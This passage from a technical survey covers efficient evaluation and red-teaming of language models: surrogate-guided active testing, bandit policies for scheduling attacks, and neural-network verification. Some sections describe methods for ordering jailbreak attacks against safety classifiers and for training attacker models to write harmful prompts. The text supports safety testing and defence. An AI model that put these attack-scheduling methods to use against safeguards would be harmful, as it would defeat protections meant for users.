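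Another option is to drop the weights. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) average the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool and use the expert labels only to improve the surrogate. They point out that weights from the first few draws reflect a surrogate that has learned very little, and that the tester cannot revise them later. Averaging predicted losses can work better when labels are very scarce, but any error in the surrogate carries over directly into the estimate. Berrada and colleagues' surrogate does not change, so this estimate would stay the same however many labels the experts supplied. It was usually worse than the weighted estimate.

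### Generated answers

In those tests, the language model picked a label or a letter. When a model writes out its answer, the surrogate's uncertainty is harder to interpret because it may concern only the wording. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) works around this by turning each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement built from the model's second-ranked answer. Its best selection rule reduced estimation error by about 40% across three question sets. But sampling by the model's raw uncertainty about those statements produced more than four times the error of random sampling on a set of biomedical questions.

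Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a different group from the one behind Weighted Ensemble, found that weighting individual items failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Better measures of uncertainty didn't rescue it. They blame the weights, which become large whenever the surrogate is confident about an item that the target finds hard. Their alternative uses the surrogate only to draw regions and divide the budget:

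1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. Answers with the same meaning form a group. The more evenly the ten answers spread over different groups, the higher the question's *semantic entropy*.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one region, and the rest form four regions of equal size, from low entropy to high.
4. Each region gets labels in proportion to Nₕ · (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75), where Nₕ is its number of questions and pₕ is the average share of the ten answers in the largest group.
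5. The tester samples at random within each region and weights its result by its size.

This is Neyman allocation, using the surrogate's internal disagreement in place of the unknown standard deviation. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so adding the constant 0.75 ensures that no region is sampled more than 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as heavily as another, apart from rounding. A confident surrogate therefore can't leave a region almost untested, and no single item gets an enormous weight.

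| Benchmark | Surrogate → target | Labels with random sampling | Labels for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

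The surrogate reduces only the number of labels needed. On MMLU-Pro, it generated about 120,000 answers to save 74 labels, which is worthwhile if specialists supply the labels but probably not if an automated judge can.

Liu and colleagues also compared their rule with the theoretical optimum, which uses the target's true standard deviation in each region. On MMLU-Redux, averaged over five budgets, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of random sampling, their rule had 83.7% and the optimum had 82.8%. At one budget their rule beat the optimum, which must be luck, because with 3,000 simulated trials chance alone moves each figure by about three points.

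So the surrogate divides the budget nearly as well as possible, but even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would cut the squared error by only 17%. Any further gain would have to come from drawing the regions better. The difference in standard deviation between regions is also limited because wrong answers to these questions are common. A region with a 10% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a region with a 50% rate. Gains could be much larger when failures are rare, as in the earlier two-region example where Neyman allocation cut the variance by two thirds, but only if the surrogate could predict which regions contained the failures.

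### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

To discover failures, a tester can choose the prompts most likely to fail, because discovery doesn't require an unbiased average. Broadwater and Broadwater asked whether a predictive model can identify those prompts among ones with the same failure-free record. In the AIRBench experiment described earlier, the run with five outputs per prompt found no failures on 4,923 prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5,610 for Gemma 3n E4B. The separate run with 150 outputs per prompt found failures on 790 of those prompts for Qwen and 214 for Gemma.

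The ranking came from boosted decision trees, a standard method for prediction from tabular data. The inputs were each prompt's embedding and 35 simple text features, such as its length, readability and whether it contained negations. Broadwater and Broadwater trained the trees only on the five-output run. They kept all prompts with the same intent together, so the trees never scored a prompt after training on another version of the same request.

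| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the top tenth of the ranking | 493 | 561 |
| Of these, prompts that later failed | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Failure share among all prompts with clean records | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share of all hidden failures in the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A random tenth would have contained about 10% of the hidden failures, so the ranking does better than chance, particularly for Qwen. However, an automated judge labeled the prompts used for both training and checking. If that judge repeatedly mislabels a certain kind of prompt, the trees can learn its mistakes, and the check will count those predictions as correct.

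Much simpler rankings found nearly as many failures as the trees. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar known failures found 190 hidden failures in the top tenth, compared with 201 for the trees. For Gemma, ranking prompts by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours had failed found 39, compared with 40. Other signals worked for one model but not the other. Choosing the longest prompts first found 35 failures for Gemma but was worse than random for Qwen. The 35 text features alone worked nearly as well as the full ranking for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. Failures among similar prompts are therefore the safer guide for a new model, and using them requires only an embedding of each prompt.

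The study compares the ranking with a random choice of prompts, giving each chosen prompt 150 outputs. A tester could instead spread the same number of outputs over every prompt. Testing the top tenth of Qwen's ranking takes 73,950 outputs, enough for 15 more on each of the 4,923 prompts with clean records. The Beta curve that Feng and colleagues used for repeated attacks gives a rough estimate of what those 15 would find. Fitted to the published counts of failing prompts, it predicts that they would expose about 330 hidden failures for Qwen, compared with 201 from the top tenth, and about 75 for Gemma, compared with 40. The fit seems reasonable, since the curve implies an overall failure rate of 6.9% for Qwen, close to the measured 7.5%.

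If this estimate is right, 150 outputs per prompt is too many for a first follow-up. Most of the prompts that are easy to expose will fail much sooner, and the remaining outputs would be more useful on other prompts. Testers could still use the ranking to decide which prompts get 30 more outputs and which get five, but Broadwater and Broadwater did not test such a schedule.

They repeated the ranking on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Without a safety prompt, the top tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, and with one, it contained 1 of 2. These numbers are too small to add much. Neither benchmark shows whether a ranking learned on lists of harmful requests would work on ordinary traffic. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that when a new model is much better than its predecessors,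 the advantage of methods that learn from earlier models' results may shrink, and random sampling can remain competitive.

### Rare disasters and isolated failures

Active testing can work as designed and still miss the failures a safety team cares about most. Suppose 5% of the developer's 10,000 conversations contain a minor failure and ten others contain a disastrous one, such as the assistant emptying a customer's account. The surrogate predicts no failure in those ten, so each has the minimum chance of being drawn, a tenth of its chance in an even draw.

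With 400 reviews, random sampling has a 34% chance of including at least one disaster, while active testing has about a 4% chance. Missing the disasters barely affects the estimated failure rate, since all ten add only 0.1 percentage points to it, and random sampling would have a standard error of about 1.1 points anyway. If active testing does select a disaster, its weight of nearly 10 adds about 2.5 points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average because these rare large overestimates balance the usual small underestimates.

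The tester can define the loss so that one disaster counts as 1,000 minor failures. The ten disasters then account for most of the true average, which describes the risk better. But unless the surrogate predicts those disasters, most runs will produce an average that leaves out nearly all of the risk.

A ranking has a different weakness, which is that it can miss failures unlike those already known. It prioritizes prompts that resemble known failures, so it is good at finding more failures similar to one the tester has already found. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, 589 of the hidden failures for Qwen and 174 for Gemma ranked outside the top tenth. The study doesn't show how many of those were far from any known failure.

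Consider again a model that always fails when a prompt contains one unusual string. If no tested prompt contained the string, none of the labels connect it with failure. An ordinary cooking question with the string added will probably have an embedding close to those of other cooking questions, all of which passed, and so will rank near the bottom. A tester who follows up only the top-ranked tenth of prompts would miss it, while a random tenth would have a 10% chance of including it. Reserving a fifth of the follow-up tests for random prompts would give the tester about a 2% chance of finding it.

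## How should a red team move its budget as results come in?

A ranking made before the follow-up tests doesn't account for their results, so the team should change its plan if the first 50 prompts on the list all pass, or if the 51st exposes a new kind of failure. The standard model for this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. For a red team, the machines are scenarios, risk categories or styles of test, and a failure is a payout. Each test may find a failure, and its result also helps the team estimate how often that option fails. The team has to balance exploitation (testing options that have failed often) against exploration (testing options it knows little about).

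Three rules for striking this balance are common:

- The *epsilon-greedy* rule picks the option with the highest failure rate so far, except that a small share of the time, often 10%, it picks at random.
- The *upper confidence bound* rule picks the option whose failure rate could plausibly be highest, which favours options with few tests.
- *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws a random failure rate for each option from current beliefs about it, then picks the option with the highest draw.

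### Three rounds of Thompson sampling

Testers usually represent their beliefs about a failure rate as a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Every option starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes all failure rates equally plausible. Each failure adds 1 to a, each pass adds 1 to b, and the average of the distribution is a/(a + b). If some failures matter more than others, the tester multiplies the draw from each option's distribution by an impact weight, then compares the weighted draws.

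Suppose an airline's support agent has three scenarios, with invented weights of 5 for issuing a refund, 3 for changing a booking and 1 for looking up a flight. The table shows each random draw multiplied by its weight.

| Round | Refund | Booking change | Flight lookup | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | 0.70 × 3 = 2.10 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | Booking change passes |
| 2 | 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 | 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | Refund fails |
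| 3 | 0.60 × 5 = 3.00 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Refund passes |

After round 1, the belief about booking changes is Beta(1, 2), with an average of 33%. After round 2, the belief about refunds is Beta(2, 1), with an average of 67%. The pass in round 3 changes the refund belief to Beta(2, 2) and brings its average back to 50%.

The method narrows its focus quickly. Before round 3, with only one pass and one failure recorded, the refund scenario has a 94% chance of being the next test. Booking changes have a 6% chance and flight lookups less than 1%. Nobody has tested a lookup yet, but even if every lookup failed, the scenario's weighted score could never exceed 1. The choice of weights therefore has a large effect on the allocation.

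### Fifty trials on an airline agent

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this method on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They had 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent, between 6 and 17 per scenario. To compare policies without running new trials, they replayed these records. Each time a policy picked a scenario, they gave it the next trial from that scenario's shuffled records. They averaged the results over 30 shuffles.

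Each scenario had a fixed impact score, from 1 for read-only requests to 5 for irreversible actions. A policy earned that score every time the scenario failed. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared each policy's total with that of an oracle, which has access to all the outcomes in advance and picks the most valuable ones.

Their main policy also used context, meaning 17 features of each scenario that are known before testing, such as whether it involves a payment. After every trial, a simple regression predicts each scenario's failure probability from these features, and the prediction counts as two imaginary trials. If the regression predicts an 80% failure rate for an untested scenario, the distribution for its failure probability is Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 65%, instead of Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 50%.

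| Share of the oracle's score after | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling, no context | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with context | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

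With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with context scored 3.5 times as much as uniform allocation. The published costs imply that it found about twice as many failures, roughly 44 compared with 22. The rest of the gain came from knowing which scenarios matter, which raised the average impact of a failure from 2.9 to 4.9 out of 5. The simple rule in the third row multiplies the same impact scores by the failure rates so far and picks at random 10% of the time. It scored within four points of the best policy.

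Thompson sampling had a clearer advantage over that rule at 300 trials. A likely reason is that the simple rule drops scenarios too early. A scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing its first trial. If it passes, the rule estimates its failure rate at zero and returns to it mainly through random picks. Under Thompson sampling, one pass only lowers the average estimate from 50% to 33%. Context, by contrast, helped early because it supplies information before there are any results, and its benefit was no longer detectable beyond 100 trials.

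Failures were also common. Of the 70 scenarios, 46 failed at least once, and more than 40% of the trials under uniform allocation were failures. A policy could therefore learn a lot from its first few dozen trials, but it could not do so when testing a model that fails once in 10,000 uses.

The score also counts repeat failures of the same scenario. In principle, three scenarios with 17 trials each could supply all 50 of the oracle's failures. Uniform allocation went through the scenarios in turn, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. Thompson sampling's 44 failures probably came from fewer scenarios, because the method keeps returning to those that have failed. Repeat failures are useful to a developer who wants to know how reliably an important action fails. A developer who investigates every scenario after its first failure may learn more from the uniform plan, or from a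 bandit that stops rewarding a scenario once it has failed a few times.

Thompson sampling used an average of only 1.4 of its 50 trials (2.8%) on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the records. A run therefore gives almost no evidence about whether those scenarios are safe, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn. The full records are also weak evidence, because a scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 28% chance of passing 12 trials in a row, which is about the average number recorded per scenario.

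### How much does the bandit itself add?

Red-teaming systems often combine a bandit with other improvements, which makes it hard to tell how much the bandit contributes. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that allocates tests among 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection, hallucination and excessive refusal. The system tests each category once, then mostly uses Thompson sampling to choose which category to test next. A language model writes each test, often by adapting a benchmark prompt, and another model judges the result. The baseline sends the stored benchmark prompts unchanged.

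The adaptive system found a higher failure rate than the baseline on every target model with a baseline result. The gap was largest for agents with simulated tools, where the stored prompts exposed almost no failures. But the adaptive system also rewrites the prompts and shows the writing model what happened in earlier tests, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the bandit from the effect of better-written tests. The failure rates also don't estimate how often the models fail in real use, because the system deliberately returns to its most productive categories.

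Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the choice of test writer matters a great deal. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 pairings of seven writers with seven judges. Tests written by GPT-5.5 had an average failure rate of 58%, compared with 13% for tests written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of writer accounted for 74% of the variation between pairings, and the choice of judge for 6%. A small pilot to choose the writer, perhaps with forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, could therefore help more than a better bandit algorithm. The judge still matters for some writers. With GPT-5.5 writing, the failure rate ranged from 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge to 77% with Gemini. Some of that range may reflect differences in the tests, since each judge's verdicts steer the later ones.

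*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because every policy uses the same library of 30 known attacks. For each harmful request, the policy ranks the attacks, and the tester tries up to five of them, stopping at the first success. A request therefore counts only once, unlike the repeat failures in the airline study. The baseline is a fixed order based on each attack's past success rate on other requests. Thompson sampling starts from the same success rates, weighted as if they came from five trials per attack, and updates them after each request.

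| Target | Fixed order: success on first try / within five | Thompson sampling: success on first try / within five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% / 99% | 86% / 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59% / 90% | 50% / 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% / 77% | 43% / 78% |
| GPT-5.2 with a defence that reconstructs the user's intent | 12% / 62% | 25% / 62% |
| GPT-5.2 with a safety classifier | 3% / 19% | 5% / 25% |

On the first two models, past success rates already predicted success well, and the bandit's exploration mostly moved worse attacks to the front. Exploration helped more with the safety classifier in place, because the old ranking was out of date. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best.

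A bandit is most useful when there is no history. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, a random order succeeded on the first try for 5% of requests and within five tries for 19%. Thompson sampling starting from Beta(1, 1) raised these rates to 40% and 64%. However, its success rate within five tries varied by two to eight percentage points across five orderings of the requests.

The strongest policy against the safety classifier combined feedback with a language model that ranks the attacks by how well they suit each request. It succeeded within five tries for 35% of requests. The ranking took about 11,800 tokens per request, slightly more than the attacks. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, the ranking took nearly five times as many tokens as the attacks, and the policy's success rate within five tries was about two points higher than Thompson sampling's. Caching reduced the price of most of the ranking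 tokens, but choosing a short test can still cost more than running it.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, allocate attempts among ten broad styles of attack, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios. Each style has its own specially trained prompt writer. They measured the bandit's contribution by removing parts of the system and attacking Llama 3.1 8B once per request:

| Prompt writer | Random choice of style | Bandit |
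|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit raises the success rate by 12 percentage points with the untrained writer but only three with the trained ones. The test set has 104 requests, so three points means three more successes, which could easily be luck. The figures also come from a keyword judge, the kind that greatly overstated failures in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

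The style a bandit chooses most often may not be the one a model is weakest to. Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose each model's weaknesses, but when they ran an epsilon-greedy and an upper confidence bound policy on four models, the two policies most often chose different styles on three of them. On GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, the epsilon-greedy policy spent 71% of its attempts on uncommon dialects, while the upper confidence bound policy chose historical scenarios most often, at 35%. A greedy policy can settle on whichever style happens to succeed early. Before a team reports that a model is especially weak to one style, it should run the same number of tests on each of the leading candidates.

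### Deciding how long to continue a conversation

With multi-turn tests, a team also has to decide how long each conversation should last. A model may fail on turn 30 after 29 harmless answers, but if every conversation runs for 30 turns, the team can run far fewer of them. When a conversation is stopped early, the tester knows only that the model had not failed by that point. Counting it as a pass makes the model look too safe, and dropping it can also bias the results.

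The remedy resembles importance sampling. At each point where a run could stop, the team continues it with a known probability and gives the continued runs extra weight. If one in four conversations of a certain kind continues past turn 10, a failure on turn 30 in one of them counts as four failures. The team can set a higher probability for conversations that seem informative, as long as no probability is zero.

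*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to repeated sampling from a prompt, to find a reliable lower limit on how many outputs the model produces before an unsafe one. A naive plan draws each prompt's number of samples at random, regardless of the prompt. When prompts fail only after many samples, sampling rarely continues long enough to reach the unsafe output, so the few prompts where it does receive huge weights. The proposed method instead chooses the number of samples based on the prompt, within the same total budget.

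*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends the approach to agent tasks that arrive one after another. Before each task, the method predicts an upper limit on the number of steps until the agent succeeds. It then chooses the probability of running the task up to that limit, and a longer task can use budget left over from earlier ones. In experiments on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, the limits were tighter than those of a simpler weighted method, and the share of tasks for which they held was closer to the intended share. These experiments measured steps until success, but the weighting works for any event that a judge can recognise, including a failure. Rare failures would presumably need a larger budget, since the tester would have to continue many runs to see even one.

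### When the search collapses onto one weakness

If every failure earns the same reward, the best long-run plan is to find the option that fails most often and test only that. A bandit that does this is working correctly, but the team ends up with hundreds of copies of one finding. In the agent tests by Zhang and colleagues, one weakness, the registration of malicious tools, accounted for most of the tests and most of the failures. Their system requires each new test to differ from recent ones in features such as language, role or format. This varies the tests within a category but doesn't make the search move to other categories.

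A total count of failures can hide the fact that a search missed whole kinds of failure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for six kinds of failure in GPT-OSS-20B. When they required the search to be varied and to cover all six kinds, they found 47 failures, including at least one of each kind. Without the coverage requirement, they found 44 failures of only two kinds. This illustrates the risk, but the numbers are small and come from one model, so we can't tell from them how often it occurs.

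One simple remedy is to cap the reward, as Huang and colleagues' score does. In Thompson sampling, this means setting an option's impact weight to zero after, say, five failures. The cap works only if the options match the underlying weaknesses. If a single bug causes failures in ten scenarios, and each scenario is a separate option, a bandit can still be rewarded for that bug 50 times.

Another remedy is a novelty reward, which gives extra credit to prompts unlike earlier ones. Novelty is usually measured by the distance between the prompts' embeddings, but Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that this distance can mislead. They compared several ways of training a language model to write attack prompts, including one with a novelty reward. Some methods produced prompts that were far apart by embedding distance but fell mostly into a few categories of harm. In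 one example, another method that was designed to produce varied prompts wrote several versions of the same request for a stranger's home address.

Their own remedy changes the target so that old attacks stop working:

1. Train an attacker model to write prompts. Its reward is the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target's answer is harmful.
2. Save the prompts that succeed.
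3. Train a copy of the target to refuse those prompts.
4. Reset the attacker to its original state and repeat the process against the new copy.

The easy weakness no longer yields successful attacks, so the attacker has to find another. Resetting the attacker keeps it from reusing what worked in the last round. The variety of prompts rose for about five rounds and then levelled off.

Yun and colleagues compared their method with the same attacker trained against a fixed target. They trained a separate model to refuse each method's prompts, then attacked it with the other method's prompts. The model trained on the fixed-target prompts still gave harmful answers to 31% of the new method's prompts, while the model trained on the new method's prompts did so for only 0.07% of the fixed-target prompts. The 31% is more informative than the 400-fold-plus improvement the paper reports, because it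 shows that the fixed-target search missed a lot. The ratio depends heavily on how close 0.07% is to zero. Retraining the copies added only 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

Yun and colleagues ran the search only against targets with at most 7 billion parameters, and repeatedly retraining a much larger target would take more compute. However, prompts found against a small model can help train larger ones. After training on prompts found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, other models with up to 70 billion withstood more than 97% of the test attacks. The method also requires access to the target's weights or a fine-tuning service. After the first round, the attacker is working against a retrained copy that nobody plans to release, so the team has to rerun the later prompts on the original target before reporting them as failures.

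### When nothing has failed yet

All these methods rely on observed failures to decide where to test more. Suppose a team has 1,000 tests for 12 equally important risk categories, and the model fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 tests in one category and never in the others. As long as every test passes, Thompson sampling favors only categories that have had fewer tests, so it spreads the tests almost evenly. The faulty category gets about 83 tests, which gives an 8% chance of finding a failure, about the same as uniform allocation.

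Even a lucky early failure helps only a little. If 12 categories have each had about 84 tests and only one has produced a failure, Thompson sampling picks that category for the next test about 26% of the time, up from 8%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, most of those extra tests will pass, and the preference will gradually fade. The airline policies learned quickly because scenarios worth returning to often failed on their first or second trial.

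Prior knowledge can give the bandit better starting estimates of each category's failure rate, and the records of weaker agents that Uesato and colleagues used to predict failures could also serve this purpose. If an earlier version of the model failed 5% of the time in one category and almost never in the rest, adding a few imaginary failures to that category's record will direct the first tests there. This history should carry only modest weight. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* shows how quickly a new defence can make an old ranking wrong, and a bandit that starts with thousands of imaginary trials would need thousands of real ones to correct its estimates.

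Graded scores let the bandit learn from near misses. Suppose a model has passed 50 tests in each of two categories, but a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 gives its answers an average of 0.30 in the first category and 0.05 in the second. With pass-or-fail labels, both beliefs are Beta(1, 51). If each answer instead adds its score to a and one minus its score to b, the beliefs become Beta(16, 36) and Beta(3.5, 48.5), and nearly all the next tests go to the first category. Zhang and colleagues' system gives every pass a risk score of zero, so near misses can't influence which category it picks, although the model that writes the tests sees excerpts of earlier answers.

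This works only if higher scores lead towards failures. A category full of borderline but acceptable medical advice might keep averaging 0.4 without ever producing a failure, while the dangerous category scores zero on every test except the one that fails. Weighted Ensemble had a similar problem with its toxicity score, which did little to predict how toxic an unfinished story would become. A team can check a score against an earlier model's records by seeing whether the highest-scoring options were the ones that later failed.

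The remaining option is forced exploration, which reserves some tests for every category regardless of earlier results. It protects against bad luck at the start, but a small reserve is unlikely to find rare failures. If the team spreads 10% of its 1,000 tests evenly over the 12 categories, each gets about eight. Eight tests will probably expose a category that fails a third of the time, but they have less than a 1% chance of exposing one that fails once in 1,000.

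## How does counterexample-guided refinement decide where to look next?

A bandit algorithm has little information about where to test next until a test fails. A verifier can make progress earlier, because a failed proof attempt often produces an input that seems to break the requirement. If the system fails on that input, the tester has found a real failure. If not, the false alarm shows where the verifier's approximation of the system is too crude, and the verifier refines that part next. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) repeats this until it finds a proof or a real failure, or runs out of time.

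### Following a false path until it gets stuck

Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced CEGAR in 2000 for *model checking*, which proves properties of a program or circuit by exploring every state it can reach. Thirty on-off switches already have about a billion combinations, so checking states one at a time soon becomes impossible. CEGAR checks groups of states instead:

1. Put the states into a few groups. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any state in the one can lead to any state in the other.
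2. Look for a path of arrows from the start to a forbidden state. If there is none, the requirement holds, because every real run follows some path of arrows.
3. If there is a path, try to follow it in the real system. If this works, it is a real failure.
4. If the real system gets stuck, split the group where that happened and return to step 2.

Suppose a dial has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. It starts at 0, moves two positions at a time, and must never stop at 7. The tester begins with three groups: 0, 7 and everything else. These groups allow a path from 0 to 7 through "everything else", because 0 leads to 2 and 5 leads to 7. The real dial can't follow this path, since it goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4. The false alarm arose because 2 and 5 were in the same group, so the tester splits that group into odd and even positions. Even positions lead only to even positions, which completes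 the proof with four groups, and the same four would be enough for a dial with a million positions.

Splitting off position 2 alone would also remove the false alarm, but the next false path would go through 4, and the one after that through 6. With a million positions, the proof would take about 500,000 rounds. The counterexample shows which group to split, but the tester still needs a good rule for splitting it.

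### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies counterexample-guided refinement to neural networks by merging neurons to make a smaller network. The smaller network's output is never lower than the original's for the same input, so a proof that its output stays below some limit also holds for the original.

This works only if the merged neurons push the output in the same direction. The method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, so that raising a copy's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. To merge two neurons that raise the output, it takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adds the outgoing weights. For neurons that lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weights instead.

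An example adapted from the paper has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It uses the common function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

ReLU(a − 2b) + ReLU(4a − b) + ReLU(2a − 3b),

and the requirement is that it never exceeds 10. Merging all three neurons gives 3 · ReLU(4a − b), which reaches 12 at a = 1 and b = 0. The original network gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 there, so this is a false alarm.

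To decide which neuron to separate, the method looks at how much merging changed each one. It multiplies the largest change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value on the false counterexample. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for ReLU(a − 2b), 0 for ReLU(4a − b) and 2 × 2 = 4 for ReLU(2a − 3b). Separating the neuron with the highest score gives

ReLU(a − 2b) + 2 · ReLU(4a − b),

which is at most 1 + 8 = 9. This proves the requirement with two neurons instead of three. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merge and ends up with the original network.

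Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with only 300 hidden neurons, that advise drones how to turn to avoid a collision. On 90 problems with a limit of 20 hours each, the existing verifier Marabou solved 35 by itself and 58 with merging. Where both versions finished, the median time fell from nearly 18 hours to 17 minutes. Merging as many neurons as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping earlier to keep the small network accurate, even though it can need more rounds of refinement.

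Merging did worse on another set of 900 problems, which tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. Marabou solved 893 of them by itself but only 805 with merging. On those 805, however, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds. A sensible schedule would try the merged network briefly, then switch to the original if the problem remains unsolved.

### Splitting the inputs

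A verifier can also keep the network whole and refine the input region. Take

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. In fact y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, but a verifier has to prove the limit without trying every x. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, works out the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0, so y is at most 2, which is too high for a proof. This bound combines values that can't occur together, because ReLU(x) is 2 only at x = 2, where ReLU(x − 1) is 1. The real value of y at x = 2 is 1, so this is another false alarm, and the verifier splits the region.

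| Region of x | Largest ReLU(x) | Smallest ReLU(x − 1) | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Split at 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Split at 1.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Proved |

Unlike partition testing, which uses fixed regions, counterexample-guided refinement splits regions only where the proof requires it. The left half needs no further work after the first split.

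The number of splits needed depends on how far the required bound is above the true maximum of y. Above x = 1, a region of width w gets an upper bound of 1 + w, so proving that y is at most 1.5 takes two regions there, and proving that it is at most 1.01 takes 100. Splitting can never prove that y is at most 1, although this is true.

Better bounds solve this problem. Above x = 1, both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. A verifier that tracks formulas in x, instead of just ranges, can prove the right half in one step. Many modern verifiers carry such formulas through the network and split on whether a neuron is on or off.

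Splitting on neurons is especially useful when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 32 regions for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for a small image with 3,072 color values.

### Verifiers in 2025

The verification contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe had 25 benchmarks in 2025. The smallest networks had a few hundred parameters or fewer, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. For that classifier, the task is to determine whether changing between one and all of an image's roughly 150,000 pixel values can change its label. These network sizes describe the problems posed, which the tools did not necessarily solve.

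Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appeared mostly in small versions. One benchmark used two image transformers, each with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its proposers had simplified the models because transformers are hard to verify.

Several tools save effort by reusing what they have already proved. NeuralSAT, which came second, records combinations of neuron states that lead to a contradiction. If it finds that no violation is possible with neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, it skips every later case that includes both states. With 20 undecided neurons, this rules out a quarter of the roughly one million combinations. The winner, α,β-CROWN, added a method that cuts away parts of a region that can't contain a violation, so later splits have less to cover. Its developers report that this more than halved the running time on one type of control problem.

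Another tool, NNV, first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries a rough approximation of the network's possible outputs, then a tighter one, and where possible an exact calculation.

The verifier can also have bugs. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains only false requirements, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" of one probably comes from a bug in the verifier.

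### When the tester can only run simulations

Interval bounds require access to the formulas inside the system. Part-X, the algorithm by Pedrielli and colleagues described earlier, refines regions similarly but needs only simulations. It replaces the bounds with a separate Gaussian process in each region, which helps when the system's behavior changes abruptly between parts of the input space.

Part-X first spreads tests across each undecided region. It then picks further tests by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new test should score below the lowest result so far in that region. This directs the tests towards likely failures. Part-X stops splitting any region that reaches a minimum size.

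The guarantee limits how much of the input space Part-X mislabels, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The input space and the score are both bounded, and the score is smooth within subregions.
- The tester knows the parameters that govern how much and how quickly the score varies. In practice, Part-X estimates at least one of them from its own tests.
- The initial tests produce a model that passes cross-validation, meaning that it predicts results it was not fitted to.

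The main theorems also assume that the mislabelled volume stays within a chosen tolerance, and a separate lemma bounds the chance that it does.

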